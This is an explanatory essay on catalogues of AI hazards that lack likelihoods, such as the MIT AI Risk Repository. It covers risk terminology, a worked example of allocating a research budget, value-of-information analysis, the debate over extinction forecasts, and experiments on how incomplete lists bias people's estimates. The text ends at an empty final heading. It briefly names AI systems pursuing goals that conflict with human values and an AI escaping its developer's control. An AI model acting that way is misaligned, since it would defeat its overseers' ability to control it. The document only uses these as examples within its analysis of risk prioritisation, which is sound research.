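# Lists of AI hazards without likelihoods and their effect on safety research priorities

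## Hazards, risks, likelihoods and the kinds of list

A list of AI hazards catalogues ways artificial intelligence could cause harm, from a biased hiring tool to help with building a biological weapon. Universities, companies and governments have published dozens of these lists, most since 2020. Their compilers intend them to help regulators decide what to regulate, auditors decide what to test, and researchers find problems to work on. Most of the lists give each hazard a name and a description, but no estimate of how often the harm happens now or how likely it is in the years ahead.

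Safety research has limited money and people, so it matters how researchers choose among hundreds of possible problems. Leaving likelihoods out of a list of hazards may change which problems they choose, possibly for the worse. Judging whether it does requires distinguishing a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### The terms

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, regardless of how probable the harm is. Examples include a wet floor and a chatbot that sometimes invents legal cases. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if it occurs. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over a stated period. The period matters because a 10% chance of harm within a week calls for a different response than a 10% chance within a century. A *risk* is a hazard considered together with its likelihood and severity.

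Risk analysts often describe risk with three questions, which the textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis* gives as what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences are. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) glossary expresses the same idea as a triplet, (sᵢ, pᵢ, cᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and cᵢ its consequence. A typical hazard list describes the scenarios, gives some indication of their consequences and omits their probabilities. If all the consequences can be measured on one scale, such as deaths or dollars, the expected loss is the sum of each probability multiplied by its consequence. The Society cautions that expected losses are informative only for large populations and for individual risk, which matters when the scenario is a single catastrophe.

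The probability can come from counting or from judgement. A *frequency* is the number of times an event occurs divided by the number of opportunities for it to occur. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a public benchmark in which GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, was tested on whether it would disclose an email address from earlier in its input. It did so in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no examples of such a leak, 51% when it contained one, and 84% when it contained three. A frequency measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others.

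A *credence* is a person's or panel's degree of belief that an event will occur, stated as a probability. A forecaster can put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, for example, even though there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. The Society for Risk Analysis gives two ways to define such a number precisely. In the first, the credence is the price at which the forecaster would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens. In the second, a credence of 2% means that the forecaster is as uncertain about the event as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 2% of the balls are red. The urn definition works better for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect on the ticket.

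*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a harm, such as users, conversations or miles driven. It is the denominator of a frequency, and multiplying the frequency by it gives the expected number of harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legal research chatbot makes up a case in one answer out of 2,000, and that one made-up case in 50 gets past the lawyer and into a court filing. The chance per answer is then 1/2,000 × 1/50, or one in 100,000. A firm that asks 5,000 questions a year should expect 0.05 such filings a year, or one every twenty years. A country whose lawyers ask 20 million questions a year should expect 200, although the hazard and the chance per answer are the same. The definition of risk analysis used by the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) separates the risk per unit of exposure from the level of exposure.

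A *base rate* is the frequency of an event in a defined class of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. To estimate the chance that a new legal chatbot will cause a false filing in its first year, someone might start with the share of earlier legal chatbots that did. Using all chatbots as the class would give a different answer, and which class fits is often debatable.

### Four ways of writing down what can go wrong

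An *unweighted list* is a catalogue of hazards that gives no likelihood, severity or rank for its entries. It may sort them into categories and describe them at length. Its strength is breadth, because a compiler does not have to justify a number for each harm and so can include harms that nobody has yet seen.

A *risk register* is a working table that an organisation keeps of the risks it faces. Each row records a risk, its likelihood, its impact, the person responsible for it and the planned response. Because the register belongs to one organisation, its likelihoods refer to that organisation's exposure over a period such as the coming year.

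*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or *FMEA*, comes from engineering. A team lists how each part of a product or process can fail and what would follow, then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Each entry links a failure to a component and a cause, which gives the team something specific to fix.

An *incident database* collects reports of harms or near-harms that have happened. Each record has a date, an account of events and links to sources. Simon Mylius used automatic classification to tag records in the AI Incident Database with the MIT taxonomy described below, so the same headings can cover both feared harms and recorded ones.

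These entries illustrate the differences with one failure, in which a chatbot invents a case citation that ends up in a court filing. All the details in the entries are made up.

| Format | The failure as an entry | What it gives on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted list | False or misleading information: a chatbot invents a legal case and a lawyer relies on it. | Nothing |
| Risk register, kept by a law firm | A brief from this firm cites a case that a chatbot invented. Likelihood: 5% in the next 12 months. Impact: high (court sanctions, loss of the client). Owner: head of litigation. Response: a second lawyer looks up every citation. | A probability for one firm over one year |
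| FMEA, kept by the chatbot's maker | Part: citation writer. Failure: outputs a case that does not exist. Cause: no lookup in a case-law database. Effect: false authority in a court filing. Severity 8, occurrence 3, detection 6. Action: block any citation that the database lacks. | A score for occurrence |
| Incident database | 12 May 2026: a lawyer in a contract dispute filed a brief with two invented cases, and the judge fined the lawyer. System: a general-purpose chatbot. Sources: the court's order and two news reports. | One event, with no exposure to divide it by |

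The incident record is the only one of the four that shows the failure has happened. Even a thousand such records would not show how often it happens without a count of the filings that lawyers prepared with chatbots. The records also include only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The main example of an unweighted list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, which are documents that propose ways to classify the harms AI could do (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain it. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, and three rounds of additions followed (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

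The team first searched the Scopus research database and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They screened 7,945 of 17,288 records, using software that learns from reviewers' choices which records are worth reading, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added 31 more that experts suggested. They included only documents that classified AI risks across several sectors, and left out those on a single category of risk or on how to assess risk. These exclusions make sense for a catalogue, but they probably removed some of the writing most likely to discuss probability.

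Five of the authors then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and the page number. A broad heading such as "privacy risks" counts as an entry, and so can a narrower heading beneath it, so 1,725 is a count of headings and not of distinct dangers. To sort the entries, the team took two existing taxonomies, tried them on samples, changed them where entries would not fit, and repeated this until the categories settled. One of the resulting schemes sorts by cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The other sorts by kind of harm, into seven domains:

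- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These contain 24 subdomains, including "false or misleading information", which would cover the invented citation, and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". One reviewer coded each entry, discussing it with the team where needed. The scheme covered 1,506 of the entries, or 87%; the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

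The database uses the word "risk" more loosely than the definitions above. Its compilers adopted the first of several definitions in the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", which requires no number. Under the stricter definitions, its entries are hazards. The looser usage is also common in the source documents. In an earlier version covering 65 documents, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that only eight explicitly defined risk, six of them as a combination of the probability or likelihood of an event and its consequences. The database gives no probabilities, even for entries that may come from those six documents.

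On the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative presents the Repository as an overview, a common frame of reference and a resource for developing research, audits and policy. In the 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues also suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and the taxonomies to "inform resource allocation decisions". They write that the database can guide research priorities too, and give the example of harms that people cause before deployment, which get little attention in existing frameworks.

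The Repository paper says that the Repository "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks", and calls for others to assess severity and likelihood so that people can set priorities. It finds that 62% of risks arise after deployment and 13% before it, but says that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that lies outside the review. The earlier version describes the Repository as a catalogue, not an argument that any risk matters more than another, and suggests adding expert ratings for anyone who wants to prioritise. A later Delphi study did this for the 24 subdomains. A gap in a catalogue is a reason to look at a subject, but without likelihood and severity it is a weak reason to fund work on it.

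### Why a count of mentions is not a likelihood

The share of frameworks in the Repository that mention a hazard does not measure how often that hazard causes harm, though readers may be tempted to use it that way because the Repository has no likelihoods. Calculating that frequency would require dividing the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm, and the share is based only on counts of documents.

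How often documents cover a hazard can differ greatly from how often it happens. Slattery and colleagues report that some 60% of the 74 documents cover "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", while 37% cover "false or misleading information". Yet chatbots make false statements far more often than people use AI to cause mass harm. The writers may well have had severity in mind, which is a good reason to include a hazard but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

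The mentions are not independent either. Three of the 74 documents are successive taxonomies from one group led by Laura Weidinger at DeepMind, so that group's view of what belongs on a list counts three times. The 2021 and 2022 taxonomies cover the same thirteen subdomains, and the 2023 taxonomy adds two more. In the 65-document version, 20 documents were narrative reviews or surveys, which tend to repeat entries from earlier lists.

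Counting entries and counting documents rank the hazards differently. Toxic content makes up 8% of the entries and appears in 33% of the documents, while unfair discrimination makes up 6% of the entries but appears in 63% of the documents. The rankings differ because some documents split toxicity into many small headings. A harm that many writers mention may be somewhat more likely to be real than one that almost nobody mentions. But neither count specifies a time period or level of exposure, or distinguishes harms that are common from those that are mentioned because they are alarming or fashionable.

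The terms used in literature reviews make this confusion more likely. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), a review of research on workers who use their own AI tools on the job, includes a table of risk frequencies in which hallucination, the invention of false content, is listed at 38%, meaning that 9 of the 24 studies examined it substantively. The review explains this clearly, but someone who sees the number in a slide or summary could easily mistake it for the rate at which the tools hallucinate.

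### Lists with partial information

Some taxonomies give a little evidence about likelihood. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), the first of the Weidinger group's three taxonomies, marked each risk as "observed" if it had already occurred and "anticipated" if more work was needed to show that it happens in the real world. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) kept this distinction in its list of 21 risks in six areas. That list was the starting point for the MIT Repository's domains, but the Repository did not include the distinction among its categories.

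The label shows only whether a harm has happened at least once. An "observed" harm may have happened twice or two million times, and an "anticipated" harm may be more likely to occur next year than a very rare observed one. The labels from 2021 and 2022 describe language models from before ChatGPT's release, so they are now of historical interest.

Newer taxonomies start from events instead. The MIT AI Risk Repository added two of these in December 2025. Li and colleagues built one from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie, at the research organisation MITRE, built the other from 135 incidents with chatbots. Their categories are based on things that have happened, but they don't include data on exposure, and they leave out any harm that has yet to occur.

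Omitting likelihoods from a list of hazards may not affect research. A scientist who picks a problem from the list may already know roughly how likely it is, or may have good reasons to work on an unlikely one. The omission does damage only if such lists lead researchers away from work that would prevent more harm.

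## The argument that unweighted lists misallocate effort, and its limits

The case against unweighted lists has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety research has limited money and people.
2. The best way to divide them depends on the likelihood and severity of each harm, and on its *tractability*, meaning how much a given amount of work would reduce it.
3. An unweighted list contains none of this information.
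4. Readers make up for the gap by treating the entries as equally important, or by favouring whichever are most vivid.
5. Research effort therefore goes to the wrong hazards.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that someone could supply weights good enough to improve on the readers' guesses.

### How far the premises hold

Resources for AI safety are limited, but they are also hard to move between hazards. A lawyer who studies privacy cannot easily switch to protecting AI models from theft, so weighting hazards better would mostly redirect new grants and new researchers. A list may also add to these resources if an entry attracts someone who would otherwise have worked outside safety.

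The second premise is roughly right but omits neglectedness, the extent to which others have underexplored a problem. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes this factor in its discussion of how to choose research problems that bear on existential risk. Priorities should depend on how much harm additional work would prevent, so a likely and severe harm can be a poor choice for the next researcher if hundreds of people already work on it.

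Readers can partly judge severity from the names in an unweighted list, since anyone can tell that "mass harm" is worse than "toxic content". Likelihood is harder to guess. A specialist may already know how likely each hazard is, but a new student or a funder who covers many subjects often will not.

How readers fill in the missing likelihoods is a question for experiments, and some evidence fits the premise. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths found that people spread a budget across several existential risks more evenly than was best. On vividness, Hammitt reports in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that the US Environmental Protection Agency's resources followed public perception rather than its staff's view of the largest risks.

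### A worked example

Suppose four hazards, A to D, have expected harms of 100, 10, 1 and 1, and a planner has 4 units of work to divide among them. Putting x units of work into a hazard cuts its expected harm from w to w·e^(−x), so each unit removes 63% of the harm that remains.

A planner with an unweighted list might give each hazard one unit. That leaves 112 × e^(−1) = 41.2.

With the weights, the planner can put each bit of work where it prevents the most harm, which under this formula is always the hazard with the most harm remaining. Work goes to A until its remaining harm has fallen to B's level, and then to both. Solving 100·e^(−a) = 10·e^(−b) with a + b = 4 gives 3.15 units for A and 0.85 for B. Each then has 4.3 left, above the 1 left in C or D, so C and D get nothing. The total remaining harm is 10.6, about a quarter of what the equal split leaves.

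The same formula accounts for neglectedness. If others had already spent three units on A, only 5 of its original 100 would remain, and the planner should start with B.

The gain from weighting depends on how unequal the hazards are. With harms of 30, 28, 28 and 26, the equal split leaves 41.20 of harm and the best split leaves 41.15, so weights would hardly be worth collecting. AI hazards probably differ far more than that, because the lists range from rude output to human extinction.

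Weights can also be wrong. If the true harms are 1, 1, 100 and 10, the planner who trusted the original weights has spent everything on the two trivial hazards. That leaves 110.5 out of 112. Let p be the probability that the original weights are right and the reversed ones are wrong. Committing to the original weights beats the equal split only if

10.6p + 110.5(1 − p) < 41.2,

which requires p to be above about 0.69. A planner who is 60% sure of the weights would do better to ignore them than to follow them as if they were certain.

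The planner can also average over both possibilities. Because the remaining harm is proportional to w, the planner only needs to replace each weight with its average. At p = 0.5 the averages are 50.5, 5.5, 50.5 and 5.5, and the best split gives two units each to A and C.

| Units for A, B, C, D | Harm left if the true harms are 100, 10, 1, 1 | Harm left if they are 1, 1, 100, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
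| Committed to the first weights: 3.15, 0.85, 0, 0 | 10.6 | 110.5 |
| Averaged at p = 0.5: 2, 0, 2, 0 | 24.7 | 24.7 |

At p = 0.69, where committing only ties with the equal split, the averaging planner expects to be left with 23.6. By the planner's own probabilities, averaging can never do worse than splitting equally, because the equal split is one of the options the planner compares. Averaging produces the equal split when the four averages are equal, for example when the planner thinks every ordering of the harms is equally likely. Treating all entries alike is then the right policy, but most people who work on AI know enough to think some orderings are more likely than others.

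The guarantee covers only the possibilities the planner has considered. If the large harms turn out to be B and D, the split of 2, 0, 2, 0 leaves about 110.

### Research on hazards of unknown likelihood

Ranking hazards by the best current guess of their likelihood may starve the research that would improve the guess. Health economists have a measure for this, the *expected value of perfect information*. Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research*, write it as

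EVPI = E_θ[max_d NB_d(θ)] − max_d E_θ[NB_d(θ)],

where d is a decision, θ stands for the unknown facts and NB is the net benefit. The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns the facts and then chooses. The second is the result of choosing now, on current evidence.

In the worked example with p = 0.5, the planner expects 24.7 units of harm without further information. Knowing which weights were right would reduce this to 10.6 in either case, a drop of 14.1 units. It would therefore make sense to spend up to 1.9 of the 4 units in the budget, almost half, on a study that settled the question, even though the study would prevent no harm directly.

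Some unknowns are not worth resolving. In the example, a planner who already knows the other three weights gains nothing by learning whether C's harm is 1 or 2, because C gets no work either way. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied value-of-information analysis to global catastrophic risks, using asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war as an illustration, and concluded that research is generally worth most when it has a substantial chance of informing a choice between options. Barrett also points out that the value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what to spend on research, since real studies leave some uncertainty.

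This is a good argument against funding only the hazards that look likely, but a weaker one for unweighted lists, because the calculation needs probabilities. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) has analysts first describe their uncertainty as probability distributions, and warns that if they understate it, they may wrongly conclude that no more research is needed. In AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends looking for the estimates whose uncertainty most affects the total risk, or those where disagreement among experts matters most. An unweighted list doesn't help find either, because it doesn't distinguish a hazard that nobody understands from one that experts agree is very unlikely.

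### Hazards that work cannot reduce much

Adding likelihood and severity to a list can fail to help its readers if the list omits tractability. Suppose that in the example a unit of work removes only about 0.5% of hazard A, and the other hazards respond as before. The best split now gives A nothing, B 2.87 units, and C and D 0.57 each, leaving 101.7. A planner who knows the weights but assumes all four hazards are equally tractable ends up with 104.7, slightly worse than the 103.9 left by an equal split.

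Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated a similar problem, comparing common formulas, such as probability times impact, with the best possible use of the same budget. Choosing by the formulas achieved as little as 60% of the attainable risk reduction, while choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% for all but the smallest budgets. The simulations favoured the simple formulas by assuming independent components and projects that don't affect one another. In practice, the benefits of different projects are often correlated, and Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that working down any ranked list is then inconsistent with choosing the best set of projects.

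The order of AI projects changes a lot when cost enters. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 workshop participants to rate the importance of possible security projects and seven other experts to rate the effort each would take. They also counted existing efforts on each project, and calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

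A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first on importance, scoring 46.9 out of 100, but its cost-effectiveness was only 0.18. A public hub of security guidance scored 8.8 on importance and ranked first on cost-effectiveness, at 2.29. The exact figures are unreliable because the panel was small and a top mark for importance counted ten times as much as the next mark down, so a few enthusiasts could raise a project's score substantially. The hub ranks first on cost-effectiveness partly because it is cheap, and a cheap project may remove only a little risk in total.

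Tractability weakens the claim that research goes to the wrong problems because likelihoods are missing. A funder who knew the likelihood and severity of every hazard could still choose badly without knowing how much research could reduce each one. But likelihood still matters, because the benefit of halving a hazard's expected harm depends on how large that harm was.

### When a single number misleads

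Assigning a hazard a probability can do more harm than leaving it blank if the number hides how little anyone knows. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) separates four conditions according to how confident people are about probabilities and about outcomes. Stirling uses *risk*, more narrowly than the Society for Risk Analysis does, for cases where people are confident about both, so that multiplying probabilities by outcomes makes sense. The rate at which a chatbot invents citations in a fixed test comes close to this condition. Under *uncertainty*, people can describe the outcomes but have no firm basis for probabilities, as with an AI system escaping its developer's control.

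Under *ambiguity*, people disagree about which outcomes matter or what counts as harm. Two auditors may agree about what a hiring tool decided in every case and still disagree about whether it discriminated. More data on how often the tool rejects people would not settle their disagreement. *Ignorance* covers outcomes that nobody has thought to list.

Treating the other three conditions as risk can produce false confidence even in a mature field. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling summarised 63 studies of the economic costs that energy technologies impose through their effects on health and the environment. Many of the studies reported little or no uncertainty, but results across all 63 differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. People who each read a different study would have come away with clear but different priorities.

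Stirling still sees a role for expert estimates, but writes that under uncertainty "calculation can only serve, not drive, assessments". Stirling's proposed remedies include intervals, scenarios and tests of how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling praises the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, whose reports give members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them. Applying this approach to an unweighted list of AI hazards would mean adding several estimates per entry, with the assumptions behind each, and for some entries a note that no estimate is defensible.

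Some engineering methods deliberately leave out likelihood scores, and there is an ethical argument for acting without them. *The Idea of Precaution*, an article on regulating biotechnology, examines the thesis that people have a duty to prevent possible damage even if they know only that its probability is above zero. Such a duty could justify some work on a hazard whose likelihood nobody can estimate, but it gives no basis for dividing a budget among hazards, because almost all of the MIT AI Risk Repository's 1,725 entries have a probability above zero.

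### The dispute over probabilities of extinction

Probability estimates are harder to justify for extinction than for any other AI hazard. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept an estimate, and that none of them works for extinction.

Car insurers estimate risk from past cases, but extinction from AI has no suitable class of past cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor guides to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. For asteroids, scientists can use a theory to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely.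 In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave a figure at least 100 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor say good track records would not resolve this, because overestimating rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the better forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. The numbers are so large partly because few of these events are rare. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be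 enough under the first rule. That would still only show who was better at forecasting other rare events, and this skill might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or take up forecasting. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

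One reader replied beneath the essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader added that a robust policy should also do well if the risk is high. This reply seems right, because calling a risk negligible is itself an estimate, and "a range of possible estimates" needs an upper and a lower bound. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues that governments should base their policy on catastrophes on cost-benefit analysis, and that this would justify much more spending even if only people alive today counted. But cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so this argument does not answer the complaint that they are unreliable.

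Another comment beneath the essay supports the sceptics, arguing that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which they cannot learn from a probability of doom alone. That probability already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent doom. There is also no clear baseline without prevention, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making good products. Setting research budgets likewise requires an estimate of how much a project would reduce the risk.

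Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction from AI in public policy, especially to justify limits on people's freedom, but accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation that funds a study of AI deception doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. They favour forecasting AI's economic effects and its progress on tests of ability, and their argument doesn't rule out measuring how often chatbots give false answers. It therefore supports omitting likelihoods for only a few entries on a list of hazards.

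The worked example shows roughly how accurate a weight has to be. Suppose the planner believes A's harm is 100 when it is really 10, and the other weights are right. The planner's split leaves 6.7, still better than the 8.1 left by splitting equally. If A's true harm is 1, the planner's split leaves 6.3 and the equal split leaves 4.8, so a hundredfold error here makes the planner's split worse than an equal one. Forecasters disagree about extinction by a factor of a hundred or more, so a funder should average over the forecasts, or hedge between them, instead of picking one.

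### Listing before weighting

A harm has to be described before anyone can estimate its likelihood. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into building scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating each scenario's likelihood and severity. They argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs, but that meaningful estimates first require a coherent scenario. The Delphi study of the MIT subdomains, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed this order.

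Requiring a numerical likelihood for every entry from the start would probably make lists worse, because compilers would drop the hazards they could not quantify, including the newest ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its method of selecting scenarios favours historically common ones. Stirling gives examples of harms that dissenters warned about before anyone had formally assessed them as risks, including damage to the ozone layer and the spread of mad cow disease through animal feed.

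Whether the missing likelihoods matter therefore depends on how people use the list. The MIT Repository suggests using it as a checklist for design reviews, which works without likelihoods because the purpose is to keep reviewers from forgetting something. It also suggests that companies use the list to decide where resources go, but a company that did this would have to find the likelihoods somewhere else.

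## Experiments on how a list changes judgements and budgets

People who read a list without likelihoods have to supply their own, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied how they do so. In a typical experiment, two groups see the same possibilities listed in different ways, then estimate how probable each one is or divide money among them. Both groups have the same facts, so a difference in their answers comes from how the possibilities are listed. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, but a few groups were professionals. None of the experiments tested research funders, and they covered everyday topics such as car trouble and student aid, so applying their results to AI safety takes some extrapolation.

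### Guessing frequencies from a bare list

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a task much like reading an unweighted list. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, saw 41 causes of death and estimated how many Americans each one killed in a year. The researchers gave them only one figure, 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents.

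The participants mostly knew which causes of death were the most and least common, but their estimates were far too close together. Heart disease killed about 738,000 Americans a year and botulism killed two, a ratio of about 369,000 to 1. The participants estimated about 23,600 and 183 deaths, a ratio of only 129 to 1. A reader who ranks hazards correctly but underestimates the differences between them will still spread effort too evenly.

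Some errors reflected how vivid the cause of death was. The participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many. Their estimates also tracked news coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. With the true frequencies held constant, the correlation between the participants' estimates and the number of deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues point out that coverage and readers' views could influence each other in either direction, since editors may print what readers already care about.

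The participants were also overconfident. In a follow-up, people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Odds of 100 to 1 imply being right about 99% of the time, but people who gave those odds were right 73% of the time. A 20-minute lesson on probability and odds helped only somewhat. A planner this overconfident about a set of weights would see no reason to hedge against the weights being wrong.

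### Leaving causes off a list

In 1978 the same three psychologists published the best-known experiment on omissions. It used a *fault tree*, a diagram that shows the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that would not start. One group of students saw a full tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches.

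Removing a branch from the tree does not stop cars from failing in that way, so people who see a shorter tree should add the missing branches' share to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems, but they attributed 14.0%.

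| Participants | Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share a consistent judge would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | Full | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Without battery, fuel system and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | Full | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Without starting system, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

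The rest of the missing share went to the branches still listed. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics gave "other problems" about half of what they should have, which was slightly better than the students, who gave it about a third. With so few mechanics, though, the difference could be due to chance.

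A second study with students produced the same result. Those who saw a shorter tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole danger look smaller and shift attention to the items on it.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1978 paper *Fault Trees* (reprinted 2012) also reports that when one branch was split into two, people gave the two together more weight than the single branch. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. If the same is true of hazard lists, the number of headings a subject gets matters more than the length of the text beneath them.

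### Why the list affects the estimates

One explanation for the car results is that causes missing from the diagram do not come to mind. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call *availability*, and a diagram without an ignition branch doesn't remind them of ignition trouble. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other explanations. One was that the headings are ambiguous, so people file a missing cause under a branch they can see. The other was that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was and separately recorded which causes people could think of, and the results supported availability.

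Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo had earlier found the same bias in professional managers. Their remedy was to have people think of further causes before estimating. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still moved too little to the "other" category.

A different explanation is that people begin by giving every item on the list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call the equal starting point an *ignorance prior*. They call the resulting bias *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how the list partitions, or divides up, the possibilities. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*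 models a judged probability as a combination of the person's evidence and a belief that all the items are equally likely. For a list of n items, a simple version is

judged probability = λ/n + (1 − λ)s,

where s is the probability that the person's own knowledge supports, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards equality. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and that someone's knowledge supports a probability of 5% for some event. On a list of four items, that person will give it 13%. On a list of twenty, the same person will give it 5%.

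This formula can explain only part of the car results. The students with the full tree gave mischief 5.1%, so λ/7 was at most 0.051 and λ was at most about 0.36. In the full tree, the three branches that one of the shorter trees left out, plus "other problems", make up four of the seven items. In the shorter tree, "other problems" has to cover all four but is only one item of four. The pull towards equality therefore lowers its share by λ(4/7 − 1/4), which is at most 11 percentage points. The actual shortfalls were 33 and 38 points. Unless the pull was much stronger for the shorter trees, about two-thirds of the effect had some other cause. The obvious candidate is that students failed to think of the missing branches.

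Fox and Clemen ran five studies and argue that neither availability nor ambiguity fully accounts for the bias. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but still present among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that helps organisations make choices by putting probabilities on outcomes. A funder might hire such experts to add likelihoods to a list.

A change of wording can produce the bias even when no possibility is left out. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), while asking whether next week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. The two questions mean the same thing, but Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people gave higher probabilities when asked the first. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under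 uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. The average answers were 32% to the first Sunday question and 27% to the second.

The wording also shifted estimates of whether the hottest day would be a weekday and whether a job applicant would get an offer, and it slightly affected answers to a question about a lacrosse title. It had no clear effect on estimates of which share price would rise the most, or on whether people chose to bet on one. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in 2003. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

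People's answers still depend on how researchers divide up the possibilities when they give ranges, so replacing single numbers with ranges, as Stirling recommends when probabilities are uncertain, does not solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports this effect in two studies that asked untrained people for a lower and an upper probability for each event.

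### Dividing money

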